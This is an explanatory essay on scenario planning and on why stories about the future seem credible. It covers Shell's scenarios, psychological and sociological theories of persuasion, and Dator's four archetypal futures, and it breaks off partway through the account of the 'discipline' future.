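# How narratives and worldviews make visions of the future seem credible

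## Scenarios, narratives and worldviews: the basic terms

A scenario is a description, usually in story form, of how the future might unfold, and is normally one of a set of alternatives. Oil companies, armed forces, city governments and climate scientists write scenarios to prepare for conditions that nobody can know in advance. Readers cannot check a scenario against facts that do not exist yet, so they have to judge it by the story itself, what they know about the people who wrote it, and their own beliefs about how the world works. Researchers in several disciplines have studied how much each of these contributes to making a vision of the future seem credible. They give some ordinary words specialized meanings, and do not always agree on those meanings.

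### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is. "This town will have 52,000 inhabitants in 2050" is a forecast, with or without "there is a 70 percent chance that" in front of it. A projection states only what follows if certain assumptions hold. The Office for National Statistics publishes population projections for the United Kingdom based on assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration, and warns readers that "they are not forecasts." A projection can be sound even if the population turns out quite differently, as long as the result follows from the assumptions.

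Official bodies distinguish projections from forecasts in different ways. In the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Forecasts and projections*, a projection rolls past trends forward, while a forecast also allows for planned or potential changes of policy. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, instead distinguishes a projection by its dependence on assumptions, which may include future social and technological developments that break with past trends. *The ONS is too optimistic about the UK’s demographic prospects*, a commentary by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, calls the difference between projections and forecasts "a distinction without difference". That goes too far as a matter of logic, but it has some force as a remark about how people use the figures. Somebody chose those assumptions over others, and a council that builds schools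 for the projected number of children has treated the projection as a forecast.

A scenario is even less like a prediction. The IPCC defines it as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on coherent and consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices or the rate of technological change. Planners have offered many other definitions, and complaints about the confusion are almost as old as the method. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) tested this complaint by searching the literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that actually defined the term, and built a composite definition from the most frequent words. In this definition, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces that shape it. It is possible, plausible and internally consistent, takes the form of a story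 or narrative description, and belongs to a systematically prepared set whose members differ in meaningful ways. References to the future and to outside forces made up 45 percent of the vocabulary they analysed, plausibility and story form 34 percent, and membership of a varied set 21 percent.

They concluded that the field is less confused than its researchers say. That seems fair, with two reservations. Their library came mostly from one school, known as intuitive logics, in which a group develops a few plausible stories through discussion. Definitions from other schools, which start from the futures people prefer or from the most probable ones, might have produced a different composite. A word count can also make agreement look closer than it is. "Plausible" occurs 19 times in the 77 definitions and "story" 18 times, so more than half of the definitions contain neither word, though some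 no doubt use a near-synonym.

### Possible, plausible, probable, desirable

Four judgements about a future are easy to confuse. Calling it possible means only that nothing rules it out. Calling it plausible means that it could happen and is coherent, without putting a number on how likely it is. Judging its probability means giving that number, or at least ranking it against other futures by likelihood. Judging its desirability means deciding whether anyone should want it.

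A scenario from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell shows how much the four can differ. In 1972 the company's planners described a world in which demand for oil kept climbing and supply kept up. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), a first-hand history by the man who led the team, calls this the "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find enormous reserves everywhere at once, producer countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted and save the proceeds while inflation eroded them, and no war or accident could ever create a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 percent in each oil province. If the provinces were independent of each other, the chance of success in even three of them would be below 3 percent. The scenario was also implausible, because it required governments to act against their own plain interest.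 Yet it was the most desirable future available for managers who wanted to keep building refineries. Wack himself blurs the terms, introducing the miracles as "extremely unlikely" and a few lines later calling the required output "clearly an impossibility".

Theorists have had the most trouble with plausibility. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) reports no consensus on what the word means or how to assess it. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) proposes that a scenario is plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable". In *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, Eidinow and Ramirez instead describe plausibility as emerging in conversation. One person proposes a story, another objects, and the first revises it, and they repeat this until both accept a version that they can take to a third person. A shared sense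 of what "feels right", which varies with culture, helps to decide when they stop. The two accounts could easily lead to different judgments of the same scenario, since a like-minded group may soon agree on a story with very little evidence behind it.

The history of the word "plausibility" gives some reason to distrust it. Eidinow and Ramirez trace an early sense, a disposition to approve, to 1558, and they describe how probability later acquired a calculus while plausibility kept its association with merely appearing believable. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, argues that futures practitioners should keep the three terms strictly apart. Shell's planners left probabilities out for a practical reason, which was that assigning them properly takes a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can write such a list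 for a distant future. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reply that the field has made too much of the choice between plausibility and probability and should look for ways to combine them. Even if they are right, the distinction still matters when reading the evidence. People who find a story easier to imagine after hearing it do not necessarily think it more likely to happen, so a study of how easily they can imagine it does not measure how likely they think it is.

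### One town, two stories

A narrative is an account that links events by time and cause, told from some point of view. A worldview is a person's or group's basic beliefs about how nature, people and society work and what matters. An imaginary town of 40,000 people illustrates what each contributes. Its official projection is 52,000 inhabitants in 2050, nearly a third of them over 65.

In one account of that town, families fill the new estates on the northern edge, and their taxes pay for a tram line and a second clinic. Employers move in because there are more customers. Older residents, who have time and decent pensions, keep the theatre open. In another account, the same 12,000 newcomers need water that the river cannot supply in August. The estates have covered the last farmland, the clinic's waiting list has doubled, and working adults, a shrinking share of the population, pay for everybody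 else's care.

Both writers use the projection's numbers correctly, but the projection does not include the claims that growth pays for trams or empties rivers. Each writer added a causal link based on a worldview. The first believes that growth creates the means to solve the problems it brings, and the second believes that growth uses up the things it depends on. The stories are also told from different points of view. The first would come naturally from the council's economic development office, and the second perhaps from somebody who has fished the river for forty years. A reader who shares one of these worldviews may not notice that the matching story contains any assumptions.

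People also make very different narratives from the same real research findings, as Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) observe in *Anticipating futures*. Results on global warming can feed dystopian novels or constructive policy. The public debate on population includes both the fear that the Earth cannot sustain more people and the fear that economies will fail without them. The paper, by twenty academics from fields as far apart as engineering and fiction, draws on two workshops and a wide reading of the literature. It offers an informed argument but does not measure how often findings are used in such different ways.

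Organisations also have worldviews. Wack noticed during a sabbatical in Japan that the steelmaker Nippon Steel did not "see" the steel market as its French counterpart Usinor did, and that each company behaved rationally given what it saw. He summed up Shell's outlook before 1973 as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets".

### Credibility and legitimation

Plausibility is a property of a scenario's content. Credibility is an audience's readiness to take the scenario seriously, which also depends on who produced it and how. An audience could respond very differently to the same account of a town in 2050 depending on whether it came from an anonymous pamphlet or a government commission. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) gives an example from Shell. Senior leaders were more involved in Shell's later scenarios than in its famous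 early ones, and the later ones reached deeper into the company although they were "perhaps less brilliant or farsighted".

Legitimation means making a vision of the future, and the actions it calls for, seem justified and acceptable. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, interprets the company's scenarios largely as attempts at legitimation. Around 1970, oil-producing countries, Western governments and environmentalists were disputing the role of the multinational oil company, and the scenarios projected futures in which such a company served a common good. In a 1979 document on local resistance to large industrial projects, and in related scenarios, planners advised involving residents early so that they would feel they were "creating their own future". Such archives are good evidence of what planners intended, but much weaker evidence of whether they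 persuaded anyone outside the company.

A scenario can be credible without legitimating the future it describes. In 1967 Shell took part in an exercise that produced a "world of internal contradictions", where governments regulate the oil industry heavily and the big companies decline and die. The managers took this seriously enough to conclude that they must cultivate governments more carefully, but it hardly made the death of their industry acceptable to them. A vision can also legitimate spending without being credible. The council of the imaginary town might win broad approval, and a budget, for a vision of 2050 with a car-free centre and work for everyone, even though few residents expect it to come true.

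### How scenarios came into planning, and why planners turned to stories

The management magazine *strategy+business* traces the scenario method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at the American defence think tank Rand, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The name came from film and theatre. According to one version repeated by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario" because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked that the word emphasised making a story or myth more than forecasting. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" meant to draw attention to causes and decision points. The French government and the US military were also early users in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing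 Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

Shell brought the method into business. Since 1965 the company had run a planning system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed more of the same. Internal studies of the more distant future then suggested that the oil market would shift in favour of sellers, which made relying on those forecasts look dangerous. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland had joined Kahn's 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute, and by September 1972 their team was showing top management scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Much of the method's prestige rests on that episode, but the story calls for some caution because Wack was describing his own success, and *Ghost in a Shell* describes his disciple Peter Schwartz as continuing a "mythologization" of the tool. Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains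 that Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Consultants brought the method to other multinationals in the 1980s. Meanwhile, futures studies grew into an academic field with its own journals, more than two dozen ways of building scenarios, and schemes for classifying them, of which Jim Dator's four alternative futures became one of the best known.

The turn to narrative had a practical cause. Wack found that a first set of scenarios, each internally consistent and full of figures, gave experienced managers nothing to act on. He calls such scenarios "first-generation". They only put numbers on obvious uncertainties (oil at $20 or at $40). Managers seemed to appreciate the 1972 set in the meeting room, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. From then on Wack tried to change managers' picture of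 reality, which he called their "microcosm". *Ghost in a Shell* suggests there was also a political cause. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scholars and business people, published *The Limits to Growth*, with computer models of a world running short of resources. Kahn and others saw scenarios as an alternative to those models that left room for a future without such limits. Storytelling has since spread through the reports of governments, companies and charities. *Back to the Future?* (2026) welcomes this "narrative turn" but argues that neither futurists nor literary scholars have usable critical tools for reading the results.

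### Which comes first, the story or the belief?

Drawing on his own experience, Wack advised planners always to include one scenario without surprises, because managers who meet only alien possibilities will probably feel threatened and "reject it out of hand". This gives reason to doubt his programme's assumption that a good enough story can change a worldview. If audiences behave this way, a story's success may mainly be a sign that it already suited their worldview.

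A case from NASA, the American space agency, fits both readings. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of a twenty-year strategy for the Johnson Space Center, home of the agency's human spaceflight programme. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which confirmed the traditional assumptions. Over time, though, the centre took up the partnership idea, formed alliances with industry and adopted the vocabulary of the scenarios. The scenario may have gradually persuaded the leaders, or they may have changed their minds because private companies began to fly people into space, with the scenario only giving them words for what they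 could now see. The lead researcher had spent more than three decades inside the agency, but no single case can show what the leaders would have come to believe without the scenarios.

A story may change what people believe about the future, or people may accept the stories that suit them. To find out which, a researcher needs to compare people who heard or read a story with similar people who did not, and to know what both groups believed beforehand.

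## Theories of why a story about the future convinces

A comparison of this kind can show whether a story changed people's beliefs, but not why. Psychologists, sociologists and futures researchers have variously attributed a story's power to what its author left out, the feelings it arouses, its form, the authority behind it, and the beliefs its readers already hold. These explanations could all be true at once, which makes them hard to test against each other.

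### Reduction

Suppose a town council lists ten things it cannot know about 2050, such as whether the largest employer will stay, whether the river will still supply enough water in August, and whether the national government will still subsidise the town. If each question has two possible answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The council would need about 17 hours to spend one minute on each.

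Planners often deal with the large number of possible futures by using a two-by-two matrix. They choose the two uncertainties that seem to matter most (say, jobs and water), reduce each to two extremes, and write a story for each of the four combinations. If there are ten uncertainties with two outcomes each, the other eight can still combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways in each corner of the matrix. The writer settles on one of these, often without discussing the rest. The four stories therefore describe 4 of the 1,024 possible futures, or about 0.4 percent. Some of the 1,024 may contradict themselves, which would lower the count, but most real uncertainties have more than two outcomes. With three outcomes each, there are 59,049 combinations.

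The author then arranges the events in a single chain of cause and effect. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 orders, and a story follows one of them. The order matters because it suggests what caused what. If the river dries up before the council builds the new estates, the council may never build them, but if it dries up afterwards, several thousand families will have moved to a town without enough water.

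Councillors can compare four stories in an afternoon, remember them the following month and ask what they would wish they had built in each. But they can easily miss an assumption that all four share. If every story assumes that the national subsidy continues, the stories give readers no reason to think about the subsidy. Readers will argue about jobs and water instead, because those differ between the stories.

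Much of this selection can happen before anyone runs a calculation. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) describes how organisations usually produce energy scenarios. A ministry, company or campaign group commissions a research institute. Before the institute runs its model, the two agree on storylines, translate them into numbers such as fuel prices and demand, and decide which parts of the energy system the model will cover. The published report presents the storylines to the general public and the assumptions to other experts, so most readers never look at the assumptions, where the choices are visible.

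Readers may then reduce the set further. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, report experiments in which people predicted market prices after learning that one government policy was likelier than another (for example, 75 percent against 25 percent). Changing the effect of the likelier policy changed the predictions a great deal, but changing the effect of the less likely one made no difference. The psychologists call this digitization, because people treat a probability as if it were either one or zero.

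The town example shows how this habit would distort a forecast. Suppose the main employer has a 75 percent chance of expanding, bringing the population to 60,000, and a 25 percent chance of closing, leaving 40,000. The weighted average is 0.75 × 60,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 = 55,000. Someone who digitizes would forecast 60,000. That forecast would stay the same if closure left only 20,000 people, even though the average would fall to 50,000.

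If readers treat scenarios this way, a council that commissions four stories to keep four possibilities in mind may end up planning for one. But predicting next month's prices is quite different from reading about 2050, and the effect has limits. People do consider the less likely possibility when it involves danger or a moral violation, and expertise may also help. In later experiments, people ignored the unlikely alternative when making a prediction but were less confident in the prediction, so they had not forgotten the alternative entirely.

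A story with a single causal line may also convince people because they check it one step at a time. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023), Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues studied 23 cases of people trying to understand complex situations and concluded that people build a story as a string of states and judge whether each could plausibly lead to the next. A story can pass every check and still be improbable as a whole. If each of eight links has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all eight hold is only 43 percent.

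### Emotional appeal

Reduction makes a future thinkable, but a council has to be willing to spend money on it. Conviction narrative theory, developed by the psychoanalyst and social scientist David Tuckett with several colleagues, is an account of how people manage to act under "radical uncertainty". This term covers situations in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. Johnson and his co-authors propose that people then rely on narratives, by which they mean mental representations of what causes what, in what order, what the situation resembles and what is good or bad about it. They describe four processes:

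1. Explanation: people adopt the narrative that seems to make the best sense of the evidence, which they experience as a story "feeling right".
2. Simulation: they run the narrative forward and imagine what would follow from a particular choice, generally one future at a time.
3. Evaluation: they react to the imagined future with feelings. Excitement draws them towards the choice (approach), and anxiety drives them away from it (avoidance).
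4. Communication: they pass on parts of the narrative to persuade others and coordinate with them, and they take up parts of other people's.

A story produces conviction when the feelings that draw people towards a course of action outweigh the feelings that put them off it for long enough to keep them acting. *Selecting futures* (Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett, 2021) applies this theory to foresight, using the example of Echelon, an American start-up that made chips for controlling heating and air conditioning. Its managers first imagined selling through the large established manufacturers, but this risked making them dependent on the firms they hoped to displace. A sales employee then proposed selling to the small contractors who customised the big firms' equipment. The engineers liked the idea because it required a new product. The chief executive visited three contractors, and one of them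 reminded him of a man who had been central to the greatest success of his career. The managers acted on the new story because it offered control over the company's future and the visits had calmed some of their doubts.

The episode fits the theory well, but it is easy to fit a theory to a company that went on to succeed. Tuckett's interviews with 52 experienced fund managers offer somewhat broader evidence. About 90 percent told at least one story with an "attractor", such as an exceptional product or the manager's own special insight, and about 88 percent told at least one with a "doubt-repellor", such as competent management that limited nasty surprises. Because these figures are based on how fund managers talk about their decisions, they cannot establish whether the stories drove the decisions or justified them later. Johnson and his co-authors concede that interviews have this problem.

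Their experiments come closer to identifying a cause. Participants forecast the share prices of fictitious companies after reading good news, bad news or none. All the news had come out before the latest price, so according to standard financial theory it should not have affected the forecasts. Yet participants expected prices to rise 4.3 percent over the following two weeks without news, rise 10.1 percent after good news and fall 5.9 percent after bad news. The gap between good and bad news was wider over a year. More optimistic forecasts were associated with stronger feelings of approach, which in turn predicted decisions to invest. Participants seem to have sorted the companies into good and bad characters and expected them to keep behaving accordingly.

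The theory's implications for frightening scenarios are less clear. Fear of an imagined future should push people away from the choice that leads to it, as a warning is meant to do, but it can also make them avoid the warning itself. When phones running Nokia's Symbian software were in decline, the company's managers understood the problem analytically but still avoided it. In a study that Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett draw on, a senior manager recalled that "no one on an emotional level wanted to think about it right away".

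Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett distinguish two states in which people can hold a conviction. In an "integrated" state, people can tolerate mixed feelings, so they stay curious about evidence against the story they have adopted. In a "divided" state, they attend only to evidence that supports it. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett cite the dotcom boom as an example of the divided state. Adding ".com" to a company's name raised its valuation during the boom, and removing it had the same effect after the crash. The distinction is useful only if someone can tell which state a group is in before seeing how its decision turns out.

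A second account of emotional appeal, developed mainly by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, explains it by transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. The reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events, leaving less capacity or desire to argue. A scenario of the town might open with a woman in August 2050 carrying water up three flights of stairs to her father. A reader picturing the stairs will probably not stop to ask why nobody repaired the leaking mains, and may later remember the shortage almost as if they had witnessed it.

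Transportation explains why a reader fails to object to a story, while the conviction narrative theory of Tuckett and his colleagues tries to explain how people come to act. The main weakness of transportation as an explanation is that absorption and agreement can each influence the other. People who already worry about water may find a story about water more absorbing, so a correlation between absorption and agreement is weak evidence that absorption persuades. Only persuasion trials that vary the story itself can separate the two effects. Absorbing an audience also doesn't give an author control over what it does next. Townend and colleagues argue that narratives about the future work by placing the audience inside that future, but that other people can hijack a narrative and even a good one guarantees nothing.

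### Coherence and form

Two stories with the same facts and similar emotional content can differ in how coherent they are. Eidinow and Ramirez, who described plausibility as something people work out in conversation, argue that this coherence is largely an aesthetic matter. They use "aesthetic" to mean knowledge gained through sensing and feeling, the kind people express by calling something elegant or ugly. People learn from their culture what sort of story is fitting. They sense whether a new story fits before they reason about it, and a story that fits seems plausible. Eidinow and Ramirez therefore call storytelling a "technology of the plausible", a tool so common that people forget it is one.

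Eidinow and Ramirez support the argument with two cases. In the first, taken from the ancient historian Herodotus, a Persian army threatened Athens, and the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians to flee because their city would burn. The envoys asked again, and this time the oracle advised them to trust in their "wooden walls" and mentioned the island of Salamis. Professional interpreters and the general Themistocles both took the walls to mean the Athenian fleet, but the interpreters expected it to lose and Themistocles expected it to win. Most Athenians preferred his reading, which Eidinow and Ramirez attribute to the Athenians' sense of themselves as people who stand and fight. The second case is a 2014 newspaper report on Miami Beach, where builders kept putting up apartment blocks while scientists predicted that the sea would cover much of the area. According to Eidinow and Ramirez, the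 scientists' story was "too ugly" to seem plausible, and the politicians' story of growth and sunshine suited the community better.

The first prophecy at Delphi was a very ugly story, yet Eidinow and Ramirez write that the Athenians found it "all-too plausible". If an ugly story can be plausible in Athens and implausible in Miami, ugliness does not determine plausibility, and cultural fit has to explain the difference. The details of both cases raise further doubts. Some historians think later writers composed the riddling verses. Developers in Miami had money at stake, which could explain the building without aesthetics. The same newspaper report mentions about $1.5 billion of planned spending on holding back the water, so someone in authority evidently found the ugly story plausible.

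Better evidence that form matters comes from research on juries. In experiments by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, which Johnson and his co-authors summarise, people read realistic trial evidence and gave a verdict. Presenting the same evidence in an order that made it harder to construct a coherent story changed the verdicts dramatically. However, jurors judge past events, and a trial gives them far more facts than any scenario of 2050 can.

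Another habit may favour scenarios in which everything goes well or everything goes badly. When people think about the economy, they tend to assume that good things cause other good things and bad things cause bad ones, so they expect inflation and unemployment to rise together. In reality, one often rises as the other falls. A scenario in which the town prospers because its river is failing, perhaps by becoming a centre for water engineering, could be sound and still seem odd to readers.

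### Authority

The sociologist Jens Beckert has a theory of why scenarios carry weight even though most readers never meet the author or examine the model. He argues that people making economic decisions face a future they cannot know even in terms of probabilities. To act at all, they form "fictional expectations", which combine known facts with assumptions and which they treat as if they were true. An economic forecast supplies such an expectation through a number and a story. The number makes the forecast seem precise and objective, where a story alone could sound like an opinion. The story gives people a reason to believe the number by offering possible causes and connecting it to what they already believe.

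Göke and his co-authors, who build energy models themselves, apply this theory to energy scenarios. Their most striking example is a set of influential scenarios published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, and based on an elaborate computer model. Bill Keepin, who had worked at IIASA, and the sociologist Brian Wynne found that simple calculations from a few key assumptions could largely reproduce the results, and that small changes in those assumptions altered them. Wynne concluded that energy models were "symbolic vehicles for gaining authority". The success of the simple calculations supports the view that the model's complexity added little to the results, but it does not show that the complexity persuaded readers or that the modellers added it for that purpose.

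A story about the future also gains authority from its author's name and from agreement with other authorities. Göke and colleagues cite researchers who avoided quoting an environmental organisation's scenario because it would not "look serious", although they did not question its quality. They also cite an analysis that credits much of the success of the West German movement against nuclear power to scenarios built on official economic forecasts. Because the growth assumptions came from the government, the movement's opponents could hardly attack them.

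Beckert argues that a forecast can be influential without being accurate, because its real function is to coordinate people. If the government, banks and builders all plan for the same growth rate, their plans are compatible, and nobody gets much of the blame if the rate turns out to be wrong. Inaccuracy probably still limits a forecast's influence. Johnson and his co-authors cite experiments in which people had more confidence in an investment with a predicted return of 8 percent than in one with a range of 3 to 13 percent, but trusted the forecaster less once precise forecasts had proved unreliable. Forecasters who write scenarios for 2050 run little risk of losing trust this way, because most of them will have retired by the time the scenarios can be checked.

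### A model that combines story, source and reader

Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, brings most of these ideas into one model. She wanted to explain why people who took no part in writing a scenario discard it or take it seriously. Drawing on the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, she relates the plausibility that readers perceive to three groups of factors:

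- the scenario itself, meaning its storytelling and internal structure;
- the credibility, in the reader's eyes, of its sources and methods;
- the reader's own worldview and cognitive style, that is, habitual ways of thinking such as a preference for quick and definite answers.

Her "perceived plausibility" is close to credibility because it also depends on the source and the method. She thinks people must find a scenario plausible to use it, but that this is not sufficient. The town's councillors might find the story of the failing river entirely plausible and still ignore it because the budget is spent or an election is near.

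Unlike theories that look only at the story, the model can explain why two councillors might judge the same text from the same institute differently, because it treats the reader as a cause of credibility. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) similarly include emotion and motivation in their model of how people judge plausibility, which they designed to explain why the public and scientists disagree about certain topics. *Behind the Scenarios* (2018) goes further and proposes that decision makers find scenarios credible only if they match their own worldview. It supports this by comparing the worldviews built into a set of environmental scenarios, but acknowledges that nobody had tested the idea with quantitative correlations.

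The model includes so many factors, though, that it can explain almost any outcome. If a badly written scenario convinces readers, the explanation can be that they trusted the source. If the author is unknown, it can be that the story suited them. To rule anything out, the model would have to specify how much each factor counts and what happens when factors conflict. Schmidt-Scheele later tested the model experimentally.

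### Explaining success after the fact

Anyone who knows which story won can explain its success by finding an attractor in it, a cultural fit or an impressive source. The losing stories usually had some of these too, but few people check. Ben Newell and Aba Szollosi raised this problem with conviction narrative theory in a commentary published alongside the paper by Johnson and colleagues, where they wondered whether the theory was "a theory of everything or nothing".

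Johnson and his co-authors reply that their theory is meant to explain decisions and cannot fully predict them, because the content of a narrative depends on too many details of the person and the situation. That is reasonable for a theory of how people think, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know which of two scenarios an audience will believe. Their better answer is that parts of the theory make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One such part is digitization, which contradicts the view that people weigh all possibilities by their probability.

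The other theories can also yield predictions if researchers write those predictions down before they know the outcome. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett expect groups in a divided state to pay less attention to information that threatens their plans, and suggest searching an organisation's documents for words of approach and avoidance. The remaining predictions in the table follow from the theories, though the theorists did not necessarily state them in this form.

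| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction, with digitization | Readers of a likely and an unlikely storyline base their forecasts on the likely one alone | Forecasts change when only the unlikely storyline changes |
| Conviction narrative theory (Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett) | When anxious words vanish from planning documents, planners pay less attention to contrary evidence | Planners pay equal attention whatever the mix of feelings |
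| Transportation | Interrupting readers weakens the effect of a story on their beliefs | Interrupted and absorbed readers change their beliefs equally |
| Aesthetic fit (Eidinow and Ramirez) | A group's earlier ratings of what kind of story "feels right" predict which of two factually identical stories it finds plausible | The ratings predict nothing |
| Fictional expectations (Beckert) | A number and a story convince more people together than either does alone | Adding one to the other makes no difference |
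| Combined model (Schmidt-Scheele) | Readers with different worldviews judge the same text from the same source differently | Worldview makes no difference once text and source are the same |

Some evidence of the first two kinds comes from finance. Johnson and his co-authors summarise a study of news reports, broker research and internal Bank of England commentary. The researchers subtracted the share of avoidance words such as "threatening" from the share of approach words such as "excited". Industrial production, employment and share prices in the United Kingdom fell after unexpected drops in this measure, and the effects lasted nearly 20 months. Before the 2008 crisis, the news had also converged on a few exciting stories with little anxiety in them. But the researchers knew about the crisis when they chose what to measure, so detecting such a pattern before the next crisis would be a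 much harder test. Gloomy words may also reflect bad conditions rather than only cause them.

Wimmer et al. (2026) tested whether stories strengthen or weaken people's preference for views they already hold. In two preregistered experiments, participants reported their attitude to refugees and then chose to read a fictional story, a true story or an expository text about migration. The first experiment, with 548 participants, suggested that stories strengthen the preference. The second, with 1,023, supported neither possibility, and the pooled data again suggested strengthening. It made no difference whether the story was fictional or how much participants needed definite answers, a cognitive style of the kind Schmidt-Scheele's model includes. The experiments examined what people choose to read rather than what they find plausible, so they do not refute her model, but they give some reason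 to doubt that cognitive style matters as much as one would expect.

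## Dator's four futures and how they were derived

Theories of persuasion may explain how people respond to a story about the future, but not which stories they are likely to encounter. Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, spent years collecting statements about the future and concluded that nearly all of them are versions of four basic stories, which are continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Futurists call such recurring types scenario archetypes, and many now write scenarios by developing a version of each of Dator's four. The set came from one experienced practitioner sorting the material he encountered. This is a good way to form a hypothesis, but it provides only weak evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

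### How Dator sorted the images

In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls that he began by assuming there was one true future, which he could predict with good data and scientific models. He soon found statements about the future that contradicted each other, yet each made sense if he accepted its premises. Some writers expected new technology to bring a prosperous post-industrial age, while others predicted overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution. He found no way to tell which was right, so he gave up predicting the future and began to study "images of the future", the ideas about the future that people hold and act on.

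Dator looked for images of the future in the long-range plans of companies and public bodies, in what politicians said, and in what laws and regulations implied about the future. He read books about the future, and the last chapters of books on other subjects, where authors often speculate. He also drew on science fiction, opinion polls, and the views of his students and of audiences around the world. After considering many ways of organising these images, including other futurists' schemes, he sorted them into four groups. Some images seemed to fit two or more groups, but most fell "very naturally" into one.

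Dator made two exceptions to his four categories. In societies where little changes, people may hold a "flat" image, in which the future is the same as the present and the past. Others believe that the future is in God's hands and that whatever will be, will be. In the Journal of Futures Studies, Clement Bezold, a futurist whom Dator mentored, writes that Dator periodically reassessed both expert and popular images, and that some of them reflected a lack of thought about the future. The exceptions could cover a great many people, since Dator finds that most people, when first asked, assume that whatever is happening now will continue. His four categories therefore classify the images held by people who expect substantial change.

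*A Methodological Interlude*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, quotes a 1998 article in which Dator admits that any scheme for sorting images of the future "does violence to the richness" of those images. But he has not published a coding procedure, and in his accounts he does not say how many images he sorted, how he chose them or how he decided borderline cases.

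Researchers who classify texts normally write down their rules, have at least two people apply them separately, and check whether those people agree more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance. Two people sorting at random into four equally common categories would agree 25 percent of the time. If they actually agreed 70 percent of the time, kappa would be (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60 percent. Without a kappa for Dator's categories, nobody can tell how much they depend on his own judgment rather than on the images of the future he sorted.

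### Why each future convinces the people who hold it

In his keynote speech *Manoa's images of the futures*, Dator (2017) argues for each future in the voice of its believers, then has the next group interrupt. Slaughter and Hines (2020) published nearly the same text in *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies 2020*. The voices are Dator's reconstructions, but they give a good idea of why a reasonable person might accept each story.

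Believers in continued growth can point to the past 300 years. Science gave people cheap energy, first from coal and then from oil. Sanitation, modern medicine, railways and aircraft came with it, and far more people could live long, comfortable lives. In this story, nature is mainly a stock of resources that people learn to use better, technology keeps replacing the old with the new, and the purpose is prosperity and progress. Dator's reading list for this future includes Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource 2* and *The Long Boom*, whose lead author is Wack's disciple Peter Schwartz.

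Dator calls continued growth the "official" view because almost every official statement about the future takes it for granted. In his account, modern governments, schools and organisations exist to build a vibrant economy and to supply the people and technology that keep it growing. When the economy stagnates, officials promise "renewed" growth. The label describes who promotes the image, not whether it is correct or whether officials privately believe it. A council that borrows against future tax revenue is relying on growth whatever its members think. Dator does not count official statements, though his claim would be fairly easy to check against budgets and plans. He also wrote that, after the economic crisis of 2008, collapse had nearly replaced growth as the official view for some people.

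People who expect collapse answer that growth for its own sake is how a cancer cell behaves. They regard nature as finite and badly damaged. Humans are causing a sixth mass extinction, and the unusually stable climate that helped farmers feed a growing population is ending. Technology made the excess possible and left the world so interconnected that a failure in one place can spread everywhere. As for purpose, they think greed has crowded out ethics. Collapse could also come from a pandemic, an invasion, a meteor or moral decline, and could mean anything from a poorer society to human extinction. Some people look forward to it as an escape from the economic rat race or a chance to start again. Dator's list for this future runs from Jared Diamond's *Collapse* to survival manuals.

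Advocates of discipline accept much of this diagnosis but think people can change course in time. Some think growth cannot continue on a planet with limited resources and that technology has only postponed the limits. Others would reject growth even if it could continue, because it destroys places and customs they love. They want to organise life around survival, fair distribution and some higher value. Dator's examples include aloha, Christian charity, the ummah (the worldwide Muslim community) and juche, North Korea's doctrine of self-reliance. He insists that discipline overwhelmingly means voluntary obedience but concedes that force might sometimes be necessary, which is a large concession given that juche is one of his examples. Environmentalists and religious communities tend to invoke this future, and public bodies occasionally do. In the late 1970s the Science Council of Canada tried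 to turn a "Consumer Society" into a "Conserver Society". Dator blames the better-financed interests behind economic growth for the project's end.

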